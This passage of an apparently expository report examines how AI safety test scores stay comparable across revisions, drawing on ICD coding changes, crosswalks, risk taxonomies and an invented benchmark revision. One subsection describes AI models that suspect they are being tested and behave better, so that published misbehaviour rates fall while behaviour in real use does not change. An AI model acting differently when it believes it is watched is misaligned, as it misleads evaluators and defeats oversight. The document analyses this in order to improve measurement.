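METR retested only 14 of its original 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. METR has results on the new tasks for one version of GPT-4 and for o1-preview only because it ran them before their developer withdrew them, while METR was still using the old software.

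How much this matters depends on what changed in the test.

| What changed | What testers need to have kept |
|---|---|
| Grading scale or reference systems | The percentages for the model and for the reference systems |
| Judge model, or the rule that assigns answers to categories | The model's full answers, and the old judge if they want to rescore new models as well |
| Some of the questions | Results on anchor items, or the model |
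| All of the questions | The model, or other models that took both versions |
| Test setup | The model, and the old software |

A model's answers are easy to store, and they are enough to keep scores comparable after the changes that most resemble an ICD revision, even if the model no longer exists. But they can't show how the model would have answered a new question or what it would have done with a better memory.

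Testers can run an old model on a new test if its weights were saved and they have access to them. In 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that doesn't oblige it to let outsiders run them. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a company may also put safety filters around a model on its servers. If the company later updates the filters, testers who request the old model by name may get a different system.

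Open-weight models avoid most of this, because anyone can keep a copy. MLCommons could freeze the models behind its v1.0 reference system and run them on every later version. If their violation rate rose from 2 to 3 percent, the test would have become harder for them. These models would be less useful for testing advanced abilities, since a small model from 2024 will fail every difficult hacking task in both the old and new versions. Testers need archived models of several strengths, including some that were recently among the best, whose weights companies usually don't release.

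### When models suspect a test

Plans to recode a death certificate do not change its contents, but an AI model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and modern models often think so. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that considers this possibility may not act on it, but its good behavior in a test is harder to interpret.

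Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of scenarios when it does not suspect a test and in 1 percent when it does. If it suspects a test in 20 percent of scenarios, it will misbehave in 8.2 percent overall. Its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in 90 percent of scenarios, so it misbehaves in 1.9 percent overall. The published figure falls by more than three quarters, although both models would behave equally badly in real use.

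Anchor items can't correct for this. They work only if a question is equally difficult for all candidates of the same ability, and here the same question doesn't test the newer model in the same way as the older one. Rerunning the archived older model wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would confirm that model's 8.2 percent without showing how much of the difference is due to suspicion.

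Stored transcripts help somewhat, because testers can use them to separate the runs in which a model mentioned a test from those in which it didn't, and publish a rate for each. In the example, the two models would then have identical rates in both groups, and the improvement would disappear. But if a model suspected a test without mentioning it, that run would end up in the wrong group.

Testers can also make scenarios more realistic, but that changes the test items, so they need a separate bridging study to compare the new scores with earlier ones. Records of how people actually use a model are less likely than any test to make the model suspect it is being evaluated. But nobody can hold the conditions of use constant from year to year, and nobody wants to wait for such data on the most serious hazards.

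## Translating between versions and frameworks in use at the same time

Bridge coding isn't always possible. A researcher may have one hospital's records coded in an old edition of the ICD and another's in a new one, with no way to recode either. The usual substitute is a crosswalk, a table that links categories in one classification or version to those in another.

Researchers often need crosswalks because versions overlap for years. Between 1999 and October 2015, the United States coded deaths with the tenth edition and hospital stays with a version of the ninth. If a woman went into hospital with a stroke and died there, her illness and her death entered the national statistics under different editions.

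### Why old editions stay in use

Statistics offices code American deaths, mostly with shared software, so the 1999 switch involved few organizations. Hospital codes also pass through clinics, insurers and billing companies, all of which had to change their systems at once. In 2004 Martin Libicki and Irene Brahmakulam of RAND, a research institute, estimated that moving to the tenth edition would cost $425 million to $1.15 billion, plus $5 million to $40 million a year in lost productivity. They thought the benefits would probably exceed these costs.

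The government moved its October 2013 deadline to 2014, and Congress then delayed it another year. The government estimated that a further one-year delay would cost $1 billion to $6.6 billion, because organizations that were ready would have to keep their old systems running. Estimates of the change's cost to doctors' offices varied even more. The American Medical Association, which opposed the change, published an estimate of about $57,000 to $226,000 for a small practice, while a later survey of practice managers found an average of about $8,000.

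Countries now face the same choice over ICD-11. In *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025), WHO tells them they can use ICD-10 for as long as necessary and will face no penalty for missing the timetable. But WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018 and would add to it only in an emergency such as a pandemic.

The 132 countries that WHO counts as being at some stage of adoption are in very different situations. Malaysia and Rwanda had progressed enough by September 2026 for WHO to include them as examples on its programs, Malaysia in *Using the ICD-11 API* (2026) and Rwanda in *From Medical Certification of Cause of Death to Statistics* (2026). Germany still had no foreseeable adoption date in December, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *ICD-11* (2026). Psychiatric Times' *Why Global Integration Is Essential for the Future of DSM* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States may not switch until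 at least 2027.

### National versions of one edition

Countries on the same edition may still use different codes, because many governments take WHO's classification and add the detail their hospitals need. These national modifications include ICD-10-CM in the United States, ICD-10-AM in Australia and ICD-10-GM in Germany.

*Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* shows how much work the differences can cause. The model was built on American insurance claims to find people with a particular heart disease, and the researchers wanted to try it on German patients. Of 946 German codes in one group of records, 721 had an identical American code and 119 matched only on the first three characters. The researchers had to work out the other 106 by hand. The result was 870 American codes, because some German codes had to go under a broader heading.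 Almost a quarter of the German codes needed more than a simple lookup, although both countries use the tenth edition.

### The types of match

The United States published official mapping files, one for each direction, for its own switch from ICD-9-CM, the old American version, to ICD-10-CM. CDC's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) explains how they link about 14,500 codes in the old version to about 70,000 in the new one. A user looks up a code, reads every row that begins with it, checks the flags and chooses the row that suits the purpose. The flags show whether a match is only approximate, requires several codes together, or doesn't exist.

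| Type of match | Example |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | 576.2 and K83.1 both mean obstruction of the bile duct |
| One-to-many | The old code for microscopic blood in the urine, 599.72, links to three new codes |
| One to a combination | The new code for severe sepsis with septic shock, R65.21, needs two old codes together |
| Many-to-one | Seven old codes for primary tuberculosis, which recorded how a laboratory had confirmed it, correspond to one new code, A15.7 |
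| No match | The new code for having O-positive blood, Z67.40, has no old counterpart |

The guide says these files "are not crosswalks", because that word suggests a single mapping that is the same in both directions. WHO uses the word more loosely, for any such mapping table.

The number of codes that match depends on what counts as a match. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* reports that 10,741 old American codes had one counterpart in ICD-10-CM and 5,297 had several. About two thirds of these codes therefore had a single counterpart, though it may not have meant the same thing. Riordan, in *Beyond General Equivalency Mappings (GEMs)*, found that only 5 percent of the new codes had an exact match, while 84 percent had only an approximate match and 10 percent had several. Each exact match pairs one new code with one old code, so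 5 percent of the new codes is about 3,500 pairs, or roughly a quarter of the much smaller old list.

Some mappings fit no simple type because the new edition both split and merged the same group of codes. *Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* calls these mappings "convoluted". They affect 36 percent of the old codes, according to the trade magazine For The Record, though far fewer of the codes specialists use most.

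For example, the old pregnancy codes recorded whether the woman gave birth during that hospital stay, while the new ones record her trimester. Neither can be inferred from the other. The officials who made the mapping files linked the two "unspecified" categories anyway, mainly to keep the number of alternatives from growing too large.

Residual categories with identical names can have different contents, because adding or removing a specific category changes what falls under the residual category next to it. Both editions have a code for "other specified bacterial diseases", but rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose, has its own code in the old edition and falls under "other" in the new one.

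### A code translated back and forth

*General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, contains the links needed to follow one injury from the new edition to the old one and back.

| Step | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original record, ICD-10-CM | S35.411A | Laceration of the right renal artery |
| Translated to ICD-9-CM | 902.41 | Injury to renal artery |
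| Translated back to ICD-10-CM | S35.403A | Unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery |

Each step follows the official table, but the record no longer shows which kidney's artery was injured or how. A patient with a cut to the left kidney's artery would get the same code. CMS explains that a mapping can go from specific to general but cannot add detail that the original lacked.

Sometimes the new edition has no code as general as the old one. An old record of a deep burn to the abdomen could mean a heat burn or a chemical one, and the coder has to choose between them. An old record of a patient who lost both feet doesn't distinguish complete from partial amputations, so there are four possible pairs of new codes. CDC suggests adopting a fixed rule for such cases, such as always using the codes for partial amputation, and documenting it. That would be consistent, but a researcher who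 forgot about the rule would find no complete double amputations before October 2015 and could mistake their appearance after that date for a real increase.

A table that translates between versions can warn users about poor matches by scoring each one. Denmark went straight from ICD-8 to ICD-10, and *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes, for harmonized longitudinal analysis* scores each of 8,596 matches from 1 to 5. About 59 percent got one of the top two scores, and 4 percent got the worst. The chapters on mental disorders and pregnancy were among those that matched least well. Researchers can exclude the poor matches and check whether a finding still holds.

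CMS recommends its files for converting large databases but tells hospitals to code individual claims from the medical record. WHO is stricter, saying that its tables from ICD-10 to ICD-11 are meant only to help people compare data, not to convert it. In the study that counted matches, 85 percent of about 29,200 ICD-10-CM codes had a single counterpart in ICD-11, 12 percent had several and 3 percent had none. Even a single counterpart may be only a rough match, so WHO's warning applies to those codes too.

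### Getting AI to build the table

Experts make most of these tables by hand, which takes years. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to speed this up. The program compares the descriptions of codes numerically and picks at least five candidates for each code. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then selects every candidate that means the same thing. For instance, an old code for mosquito-borne hemorrhagic fever should map to both dengue and chikungunya.

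They checked the program's links against existing tables in 12 tests, covering three chapters and two pairs of versions in both directions. Precision, the share of the program's links that were also in the table, ranged from 0.47 to 0.71. Recall, the share of the table's links that the program found, ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Both were highest for digestive diseases when translating from the old American version to the new one.

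A full mapping would be harder in one respect, because the program searched only within matching chapters and the team left out codes whose counterparts were all in another chapter. But the scoring was also a little strict, because 11 to 37 percent of the broader categories the program proposed were the correct parent of the official answer and still counted as errors. A stronger model would probably do better. At its current accuracy, the program is useful for giving experts a first draft to correct. Even a perfect version would only reproduce the official table, which maps the cut to the right renal artery to an unspecified injury.

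### The DSM and the ICD

American psychiatrists use the DSM and the ICD for the same patient, so the DSM prints an ICD code beside each disorder. The 2022 edition still uses ICD-10 codes, according to Psychiatric Times, although ICD-11 took effect that year.

Sharing codes keeps billing simple, but the two lists don't always have the same categories. DSM-5 made hoarding disorder a separate diagnosis in 2013 and had to give it the same code as obsessive-compulsive disorder. American officials split the code in October 2016. Until then, no one could tell from the code alone which of the two disorders a patient had.

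The American Psychiatric Association and WHO also coordinated the content of DSM-5 and ICD-11, down to a similar order of chapters, and got fairly close. Michael First and colleagues reported in 2021 that, of 103 diagnoses that appear in both, 31 were essentially identical, 52 had minor differences and 20 had major ones. Besides the disagreements over grief and post-traumatic stress, the two differ greatly on personality disorders. DSM-5 has ten types, while ICD-11 has a single diagnosis that clinicians grade by severity.

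A shared code can hide such differences. The DSM requires signs of illness for at least six months to diagnose schizophrenia, while WHO's definition requires one month of symptoms. An American psychiatrist and a colleague abroad may therefore enter the same ICD-10 code for patients who met different definitions. WHO would like software to handle this so that clinicians don't need to know which system they are using, but it warns that researchers need to know.

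John Miller, the editor-in-chief of Psychiatric Times, proposes to end the duplication by merging the DSM into ICD-12. Since nobody has begun planning an ICD-12, psychiatrists will need to translate between the DSM and the ICD for a long time.

### Fitting 74 lists of AI risks into one

AI has many more than two lists of risks, and no table of official codes connects them. The closest thing to a common scheme is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues started. It sorts every risk both by cause and by subject. Its *Repository Update* (2025) gives the repository's history.

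| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 |

The rounded additions come to about 1,870, but the new total in the announcement is "over 1,700". Farther down, the same page still describes a database of 65 frameworks. These discrepancies are harmless, but anyone who cites the repository should give the version number.

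Since version 2 of the MIT AI Risk Repository, one person has extracted and sorted the risks in each new document and taken unclear ones to the rest of the team. Under the rules in *Repository Updates* (2024), the coder follows the source's presentation of a risk without adding an interpretation. A risk that could arise both before and after a system's release goes under "other" in the scheme for causes. A risk that belongs to several subjects, such as AI-generated disinformation, goes only under the one that fits best.

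Each risk is therefore filed under one subject, which makes counting easy but leaves the risk out of the other subjects it involves. One entry, for example, covers the risk that AI-generated content spreads false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The repository files it under discrimination, so a reader who opens the misinformation section won't find the entry.

The subject scheme has also grown from 23 subdomains in December 2024 to 24 now, after the team added one for risks from interactions between AI systems. Unless someone has recoded the older entries, any such risks from version 1 are still in their original subdomains.

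A single coder cannot measure disagreement, but Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring it in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* by having the language model GPT-4o sort the repository's risks into its seven main subject domains. Its labels matched the human ones 83 percent of the time, and many of the mismatches weren't clear mistakes. For example, GPT-4o put the disinformation, discrimination and privacy entry under misinformation, which is just as reasonable as the human label. When categories overlap this much, even careful coders will disagree.

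### What counts as a catastrophe

Sorting by subject also leaves out how bad a harm must be to count. AI companies and lawmakers describe this threshold in similar words but mean quite different things.

| Document | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
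| Anthropic's current policy | Catastrophic risk | The plain meaning of the words |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Systemic risk | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | Large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no set figure |

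SB 53 also limits incidents to those in which the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

Suppose an AI system attacks a hospital network on its own and badly hurts 60 patients but kills none. That is catastrophic under California's SB 53 but far below OpenAI's 2025 threshold for severe harm. OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions "fatalities" and not injuries, but its "systemic" risks include everything that is catastrophic under SB 53, so the attack would presumably count. If an AI-run campaign distorted an election without injuring anyone, the EU code would cover it, and so would OpenAI's 2026 framework, under harmful manipulation, but SB 53 would not.

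"Severe harm" is the most confusing term because OpenAI defines it differently in its two frameworks. In the 2025 framework it starts at thousands of deaths, while in the 2026 framework it includes an incident with 51 deaths. OpenAI could therefore truthfully report that the same model poses a risk of severe harm under one framework but not the other. The 2026 framework warns that the older one may define catastrophic risk differently, but printing the two definitions side by side would help readers more.

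A small crosswalk between the two frameworks shows that most of the match types from medicine turn up within a single company.

| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Cyber offense, Tier 3 | One-to-one, in almost the same words |
| Biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Many-to-one |
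| AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy; undermining safeguards | Loss of control | Many-to-one, with new tiers |
| None | Harmful manipulation | No match |

Counts of Critical models and Tier 3 models could differ even though their definitions match one-to-one, because the two frameworks don't cover the same set of models. The 2026 framework applies only to models that the California and EU laws cover, and that coverage depends partly on how much computation was used to train a model. The 2025 framework has no such limit.

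### A crosswalk between standards and laws

Companies that operate in several countries want to know whether work they did for one set of rules will satisfy another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) connects three of the best-known frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages AI, and auditors can certify a company against it. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary guidance, while the EU's AI Act is law.

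Dhiman's table has eight rows, each of which takes a topic, such as human oversight, data governance, or risk and impact assessment, and lists the matching part of all three documents. For risk assessment, these are Article 9 of the Act, two of NIST's four functions (Map and Measure) and Clause 6.1 of the standard. A hospital that buys software for prioritizing scans could use this row to plan one assessment that covers all three.

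The best feature of Dhiman's crosswalk is that it records the result under each framework separately. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use is on a list. NIST asks the organization to measure the risk in context, and the ISO standard covers how the organization manages risk. A credit-scoring system can therefore be high-risk in law and still do well when the bank measures its actual risk. Dhiman keeps the results separate so that the bank can't use a good measurement as an excuse to avoid a legal duty. Dhiman also warns that a certificate under the ISO standard does not prove that a system complies with the Act.

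The table is much coarser than the medical files. It matches human oversight to "Annex A oversight controls" without specifying which of the standard's 38 controls are included, and it does not flag approximate links. Some of this detail may be in the accompanying machine-readable version. Dhiman describes the scheme as conceptual and has not yet tested it in real organizations. A simple first test would be to give two compliance teams the same product and check whether they list the same obligations.

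The grouping did remain usable after one revision of the law. The 2026 amendments postponed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027, and Dhiman could update the date without changing the eight rows.

### Finding results, adding them up and ranking them

Crosswalks are good for searching. A regulator interested in manipulation could start from the EU code's term and follow links to Google DeepMind's threshold for "harmful manipulation" and to OpenAI's old persuasion category. The three terms differ slightly in meaning, but the regulator would find the relevant tests and could read each definition before using the results.

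A common scheme can also reveal gaps. Rao and colleagues sorted three collections into the same categories: risks that developers mention in their model documentation, risks from the MIT repository, and news reports of incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but developers and researchers both paid them comparatively little attention. A few misclassified entries would not change this broad finding.

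Using a crosswalk to add up incidents is much riskier. Suppose an old list has 100 incidents under "cyber misuse", and a crosswalk links that category to both "fraud" and "intrusion" on a new list. Carrying the full count across both links turns 100 incidents into 200. Assigning them all to the closer category leaves the other with none, and splitting them evenly would be a guess. The crosswalk shows where the incidents might go, but not how many belong in each category. To find that out, someone has to classify at least a sample of them under both lists, as the mortality statisticians did.

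Counts of risks can also mislead because many sources repeat each other. Rao and colleagues extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from developers' documentation, and only 2,863 remained after they removed duplicates. The number of entries under a heading in a merged list can therefore depend more on how often people copy a warning than on how many different dangers there are.

For a related reason, a crosswalk can't rank models by how dangerous they are. Suppose one company rates its model Medium for persuasion on OpenAI's 2023 scale, where Medium meant about as persuasive as ordinary human writing. Another reports that its model is below Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns severe harm in high-stakes situations. A crosswalk would rightly link the two categories, but both statements could be true of the same model, so they can't show which company's model is more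 dangerous. Testers would have to run both models on the same evaluation to find out.

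## Records that survive a revision, with a worked example

Crosswalks are hard to build partly because most classifications store little more than a code and a label for each category. When a new edition changes the code, someone has to work out what happened to the category. WHO designed ICD-11 to avoid some of this work by giving each disease an identifier that stays the same when its code changes. Two recent proposals would keep similar records for AI.

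### One store, several lists

*Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) explains that earlier editions of the ICD were basically tables of terms and codes. ICD-11 is built on a database called the Foundation, which has about 70,000 concepts. Each concept has a definition, synonyms, links to broader and narrower concepts, and a permanent identifier in the form of a web address.

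A concept in the Foundation can belong under several headings. WHO gives the example of tuberculous meningitis, which is both an infection and a brain disease. In a statistical table, this would count one death twice. WHO therefore draws shorter lists from the Foundation for particular uses, and in each list it picks a single heading for every concept. The main list is for statistics on deaths and illness, and others are for primary care and for skin specialists. If a concept is too specific for a list, it stays in the Foundation, where its entry directs coders to a broader category.

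The same design would help with a problem in the MIT AI Risk Repository, where an entry about misinformation, discrimination and privacy leaks appears only under discrimination. If the list drew on an underlying store of entries, readers could find this entry under all three headings, and it would still count only once.

Countries can also make their own lists. NCVHS reports that Germany has said it needs one, and expects the United States, Canada and Australia to want them too. A key condition is that these lists must not compromise the Foundation. If countries meet that condition, researchers should have to do less matching by hand than they did with German and American ICD-10 codes, because both countries' categories would carry the same identifiers.

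### How stroke changed chapters

Stroke moved from diseases of the circulatory system in ICD-10 to diseases of the nervous system in ICD-11. According to *Pathophysiology and Treatment of Stroke*, a group of clinicians campaigned for the move, and stroke researchers had been missing out on funding for neurological disease.

WHO gives a different reason in its *Reference Guide*: conditions mainly treated by doctors other than cardiologists should leave the heart chapter. This fits poorly with the guide's statements that chapters are not supposed to mark out medical specialties, and that a condition with a good claim to two places should stay where it was. The second statement is why eye injuries are still classified with injuries.

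Moving stroke from circulatory diseases to diseases of the nervous system changes the totals for both. Suppose a country records 100,000 circulatory deaths a year, 25,000 of them from stroke, and 20,000 deaths from diseases of the nervous system. After adopting ICD-11, it would record the same deaths as 75,000 circulatory and 45,000 nervous system, so deaths from nervous system diseases would appear to more than double.

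The Foundation makes this easier to undo. *Rare diseases in ICD11* reproduces a draft of ICD-11 that lists stroke and related diseases under both chapters. With a double link like that, a statistician can have the software add stroke back to the circulatory total and continue the old series.

If WHO ever moved stroke back, its codes would change, because the first character of an ICD-11 code stands for the chapter. Codes that now begin with 8 would begin with B. The identifiers would stay the same, so a hospital that had stored them would not need a crosswalk. (They were no help with the move from ICD-10, which didn't have them.)

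A category's contents can still change under a permanent identifier. *METACOHORTS for the study of vascular disease*, written while WHO was finishing the edition, describes the new stroke section as also including "silent" strokes and tiny bleeds that cause no sudden symptoms. Doctors find these on brain scans, so a country that buys more scanners could see the section's total rise even if no more people are having strokes.

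### Retired codes

When a committee retires a code, the code remains in millions of old records, so nobody should ever give it a new meaning. The two American editions broke this rule. In the many databases that leave out the dot, E8809 means a fall on stairs in the old edition and a disorder of blood proteins in the new one. WHO put a letter in the second position of every ICD-11 code so that nobody would confuse it with an ICD-10 code.

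A concept that loses its own code can stay in the Foundation as an index term that directs coders to another category. New cases still get a code, and anyone can look up what the old records meant.

However, an analyst cannot tell from an identifier alone where the cases went. Chute and Çelik list the fields of a Foundation entry, from synonyms to genetic links, but none of them records which concept the entry replaced or which concept replaced it. That information belongs in a lineage record, an entry that states which categories a new, split, merged or retired category came from or went to.

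### When "other" fills up

A growing residual category is one of the best signs that a revision is due. ICD-10's coding system allowed only 11 blocks of disorders in the nervous system chapter, so unrelated conditions accumulated under "other disorders of the nervous system". ICD-11 gave several of them their own blocks, including disorders of consciousness and spinal cord disorders. ICD-10 also put abnormal heart rhythms and diseases of the heart muscle under "other forms of heart disease", although they had become a major part of cardiology.

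The same sign could work for AI. Suppose a test maker also logs 1,000 reports of AI misuse a year, and over two years the number filed under "other" rises from 40 to 120. A category may be missing, but the staff may also have become careless or the reports vaguer, so somebody has to read the 120 reports. If they have little in common, the list may be fine. But if 80 describe scams that an AI agent ran by itself, from the first message to the payment, the list has a gap.

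The gap may still not justify its own category. Besides how often a condition occurs, WHO considers the medical evidence, whether the extra detail is useful, continuity with earlier editions and the need to keep the list short.

Adding a category also changes what "other" contains, so totals for "other" from before and after the change are not comparable. Chute and Çelik explain that software adds residual categories such as "other" to each ICD-11 list, and that these have no entry in the Foundation because they have meaning only within that list.

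### Two proposals for AI

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes a way to record what happens when professionals such as doctors and loan officers consult an AI system. Each record has eight fields, including the question, the AI's recommendation, its reasons and whether the professional overrode the recommendation. A judge model rates how well the recommendation follows the institution's policy and how well the evidence supports the reasons.

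Every record includes the version number of the categories in force when it was made. If a category splits, the entries for both new categories list the old one as their parent. For example, a lender might divide "appeal to credit risk data" into appeals to regulatory guidance and appeals to its own assumptions. An analyst could then add the counts for the two and continue the old series. The entry for a retired category lists where its cases now belong. Before using a new version, the institution has to recheck that the judge model is reliable.

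Tempest-Walters has not tested any of these rules on a revision. The paper's only trial measured how consistently Gemini 2.5 Pro rated treatment plans under one version. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each provided a plan for each of 19 invented rheumatology patients. Gemini scored the 57 plans twice and gave the same rating 84 percent of the time for policy and 81 percent for evidence.

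One result does support recording versions. The specialists' plans scored slightly lower than GPT-4's on evidence, partly because they used treatments supported by evidence outside the guideline the judge had to use. If a later guideline included that evidence, the same plans could score higher. Tempest-Walters would therefore also note in each record which version of the policy and evidence its scores were based on.

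The proposal has two weaknesses. First, adding up the parts of a split category works only if together they cover exactly what the old category covered, and revisions often widen a category as they split it. Second, Tempest-Walters allows a change only if it measurably improves predictions, and estimates that the main test needs about 500 recorded interactions in each field of work. A new kind of failure won't have 500 records, so this rule suits routine refinement better than emergencies.

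In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe the list of risks that their company, Eticas, uses to audit AI systems. Version 3.0.0 has 70 subcategories, of which 32 are "established" and 38 "emerging". To become established, a category needs a stable definition, links to other frameworks and a description of how the risk appears. Eticas added agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, as an emerging category in version 1.1 and promoted it to established in version 1.2, after a pilot showed how to test it.

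Eticas also splits a risk that needs two different test methods and merges two risks that auditors would always test together. It has retired 25 subcategories but keeps them on file, and it redirects anyone who looks up a retired identifier.

A redirect alone can mislead readers about what an old test covered. Version 2.0.0 had a category for leaks of personal information, which version 3.0.0 renamed and broadened to include confidential business information. Eticas's worked example dates from the old version and uses published results for an early GPT-4 model. The model revealed email addresses in 0, 51 or 84 percent of trials, depending on how many examples of such leaks the prompt contained. A reader who follows the redirect from the old category could think this test also covered trade secrets. Eticas prevents this mistake by labeling the result with version 2.0.0, but it gives no score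 for the same model under both versions.

Eticas doesn't publish its emerging subcategories, so other researchers cannot try out the draft definitions or report cases under them. This makes them less useful to outsiders than the psychiatrists' conditions for further study. Galdon Clavell and colleagues disclose that the company sells audits and keeps most of its test methods private. That is a normal business decision, but it makes faults in a definition harder to find.

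### An invented revision

Neither proposal includes a complete example of a revision, so this one is invented. The test maker with the 120 "other" reports also runs a safety test. Its "cyber misuse" category has 200 items, each a request for help with some kind of attack. A model's score is the percentage of items on which it gives harmful help.

A staff member proposes splitting the category into "intrusion", for breaking into computer systems, and "online fraud", for tricking people out of money. The proposal would also drop 20 items and add 40. The 20 dropped items are faulty because the judge model often misclassifies ordinary security advice as harmful help. Most of the 40 new items are about scams that an AI agent runs by itself.

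The proposal gives draft definitions, reasons, the proposer's interests and an estimate of how scores will change. The test maker publishes it for four weeks of comment but keeps the test items secret. One reader asks how to classify a fake bank email used to steal a password. The staff add a rule to classify by the attacker's final goal, so the email is fraud if the aim is to empty the victim's account and intrusion if the aim is to get into the bank's systems.

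Two people then separately sort the remaining 180 items. They agree on 171 and use the other nine to improve the rule. In the end, 110 items go to intrusion and 70 to online fraud.

How much work the revision needs depends on the size of the change.

| Size of change | Example | Work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Hacker" becomes "attacker" | Re-sort a sample to check that nothing moves |
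| Content | Items come in or go out | Score archived models under both versions |
| Structure | A category splits, merges or closes | Also write lineage records and plan an overlap |

This revision changes both content and structure, so it needs everything in the last two rows. The first row includes a check because a small edit can move many cases into a different category, as happened when Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research. If even one item in the sample changes category, the test maker has to treat the edit as a change of content.

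The lineage records are short.

| Identifier | Category | Status in version 2 | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-07 | Cyber misuse | Retired | Split into C-21 and C-22 |
| C-21 | Intrusion | Active | From C-07 |
| C-22 | Online fraud | Active | From C-07, plus agent-run scams previously under "other" |

The last entry is a warning to analysts that online fraud is wider than the part of cyber misuse it came from. The test maker will never use C-07 for anything else. It also keeps a record for each item, with the reason it was dropped or the date it was added.

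A table of movements shows what happened to all 240 items.

| | Intrusion | Online fraud | Dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cyber misuse | 110 | 70 | 20 | 200 |
| Newly written | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 100 | 20 | 240 |

### Five archived models

The test maker has kept five models, from A (the oldest) to E (the newest). It already has their answers to the 200 old items, so it only has to run them on the 40 new ones. It uses the same judge model and test setup throughout.

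| Model | Version 1 (200 items) | Shared items (180) | Version 2 (220 items) | Intrusion (120) | Online fraud (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 20% | 25% | 20% | 31% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 32% |
| E | 15% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 38% |

Under version 1, Model E gave harmful help on 30 of 200 items, or 15 percent. Twelve of those 30 were faulty items. Removing all 20 faulty items from the set leaves 18 of 180, or 10 percent. Model E also gave harmful help on 26 of the 40 new items, which brings its total to 44 of 220, or 20 percent. The split does not affect the overall rate.

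No single comparability ratio would convert old scores into new ones, because version 2 lowers Model A's rate by a seventh and raises Model E's by a third. A test maker that had archived only Model C would have found a rate of 25 percent under both versions and might have concluded that the revision made no difference.

Under version 1, each model looked safer than the one before, but version 2 shows that the newer models have become much safer on intrusion and worse on online fraud. On the 70 old fraud items, harmful help fell from 30 percent for Model A to 17 percent for Model E. On the 30 new ones, it rose from 30 to 87 percent, perhaps because the older models were not capable enough to run a whole scam.

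Tempest-Walters's rule for split categories would be misleading here. An analyst could add intrusion and online fraud together under their parent, "cyber misuse", and continue the old line on the graph. For Model E, that line would jump from 15 to 20 percent even though the model is the same. Analysts can use lineage records to see which categories are related, but they need double scoring to find out whether the numbers are comparable.

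### The release note and the overlap

The release note should tell readers what they can no longer do with the figures. It might read:

> Version 2 splits "cyber misuse" into "intrusion" and "online fraud". We dropped 20 faulty items and added 40, mostly about scams that AI agents run by themselves. Overall rates are not comparable between versions, but the 180 shared items can be used to track trends. We will score every new model under both versions for twelve months and then end the version 1 series.

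It would link to the tables above and to a list of comparisons.

| Comparison | Status |
|---|---|
| Two models under the same version | Valid |
| Any two models on the 180 shared items | Valid, with the same judge and test setup |
| Intrusion over time, on its 110 shared items | Valid |
| Online fraud over time, on its 70 shared items | Valid for older kinds of fraud, but rough |
| Agent-run scams before version 2 | Only for the five archived models |
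| Overall rate in version 1 against version 2 | Broken |
| Cyber misuse in version 1 against either new category | Broken |
| "Other" reports before and after the revision | Broken |

The comparison for online fraud is rough because it uses only 70 items. Model E's 17 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

The comparisons on shared items also cover models that no longer exist, provided that the test maker kept their answers to each item.

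The overlap prevents a misleading headline. Suppose a new model, Model F, comes out two months after the revision and gives harmful help on 15 percent of the items in version 2. Model E's last published rate, under version 1, was also 15 percent, so a journalist might report that safety had stalled. But Model F's rate under version 1 is 10 percent, and Model E's rate under version 2 is 20 percent, so the rate has fallen by 5 points under both versions.

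After twelve months, the test maker publishes the last version 1 scores. Its graphs leave a gap between the end of the old line and the start of the new one. It stores the old items, answers, judge model and software in case somebody finds a mistake. The 180 shared items can continue as anchor items as long as they stay secret.

An overlap between versions needs an end date, or the test maker will still be running version 1 when version 4 comes out. Companies could also quote whichever version makes them look best.

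### What it costs

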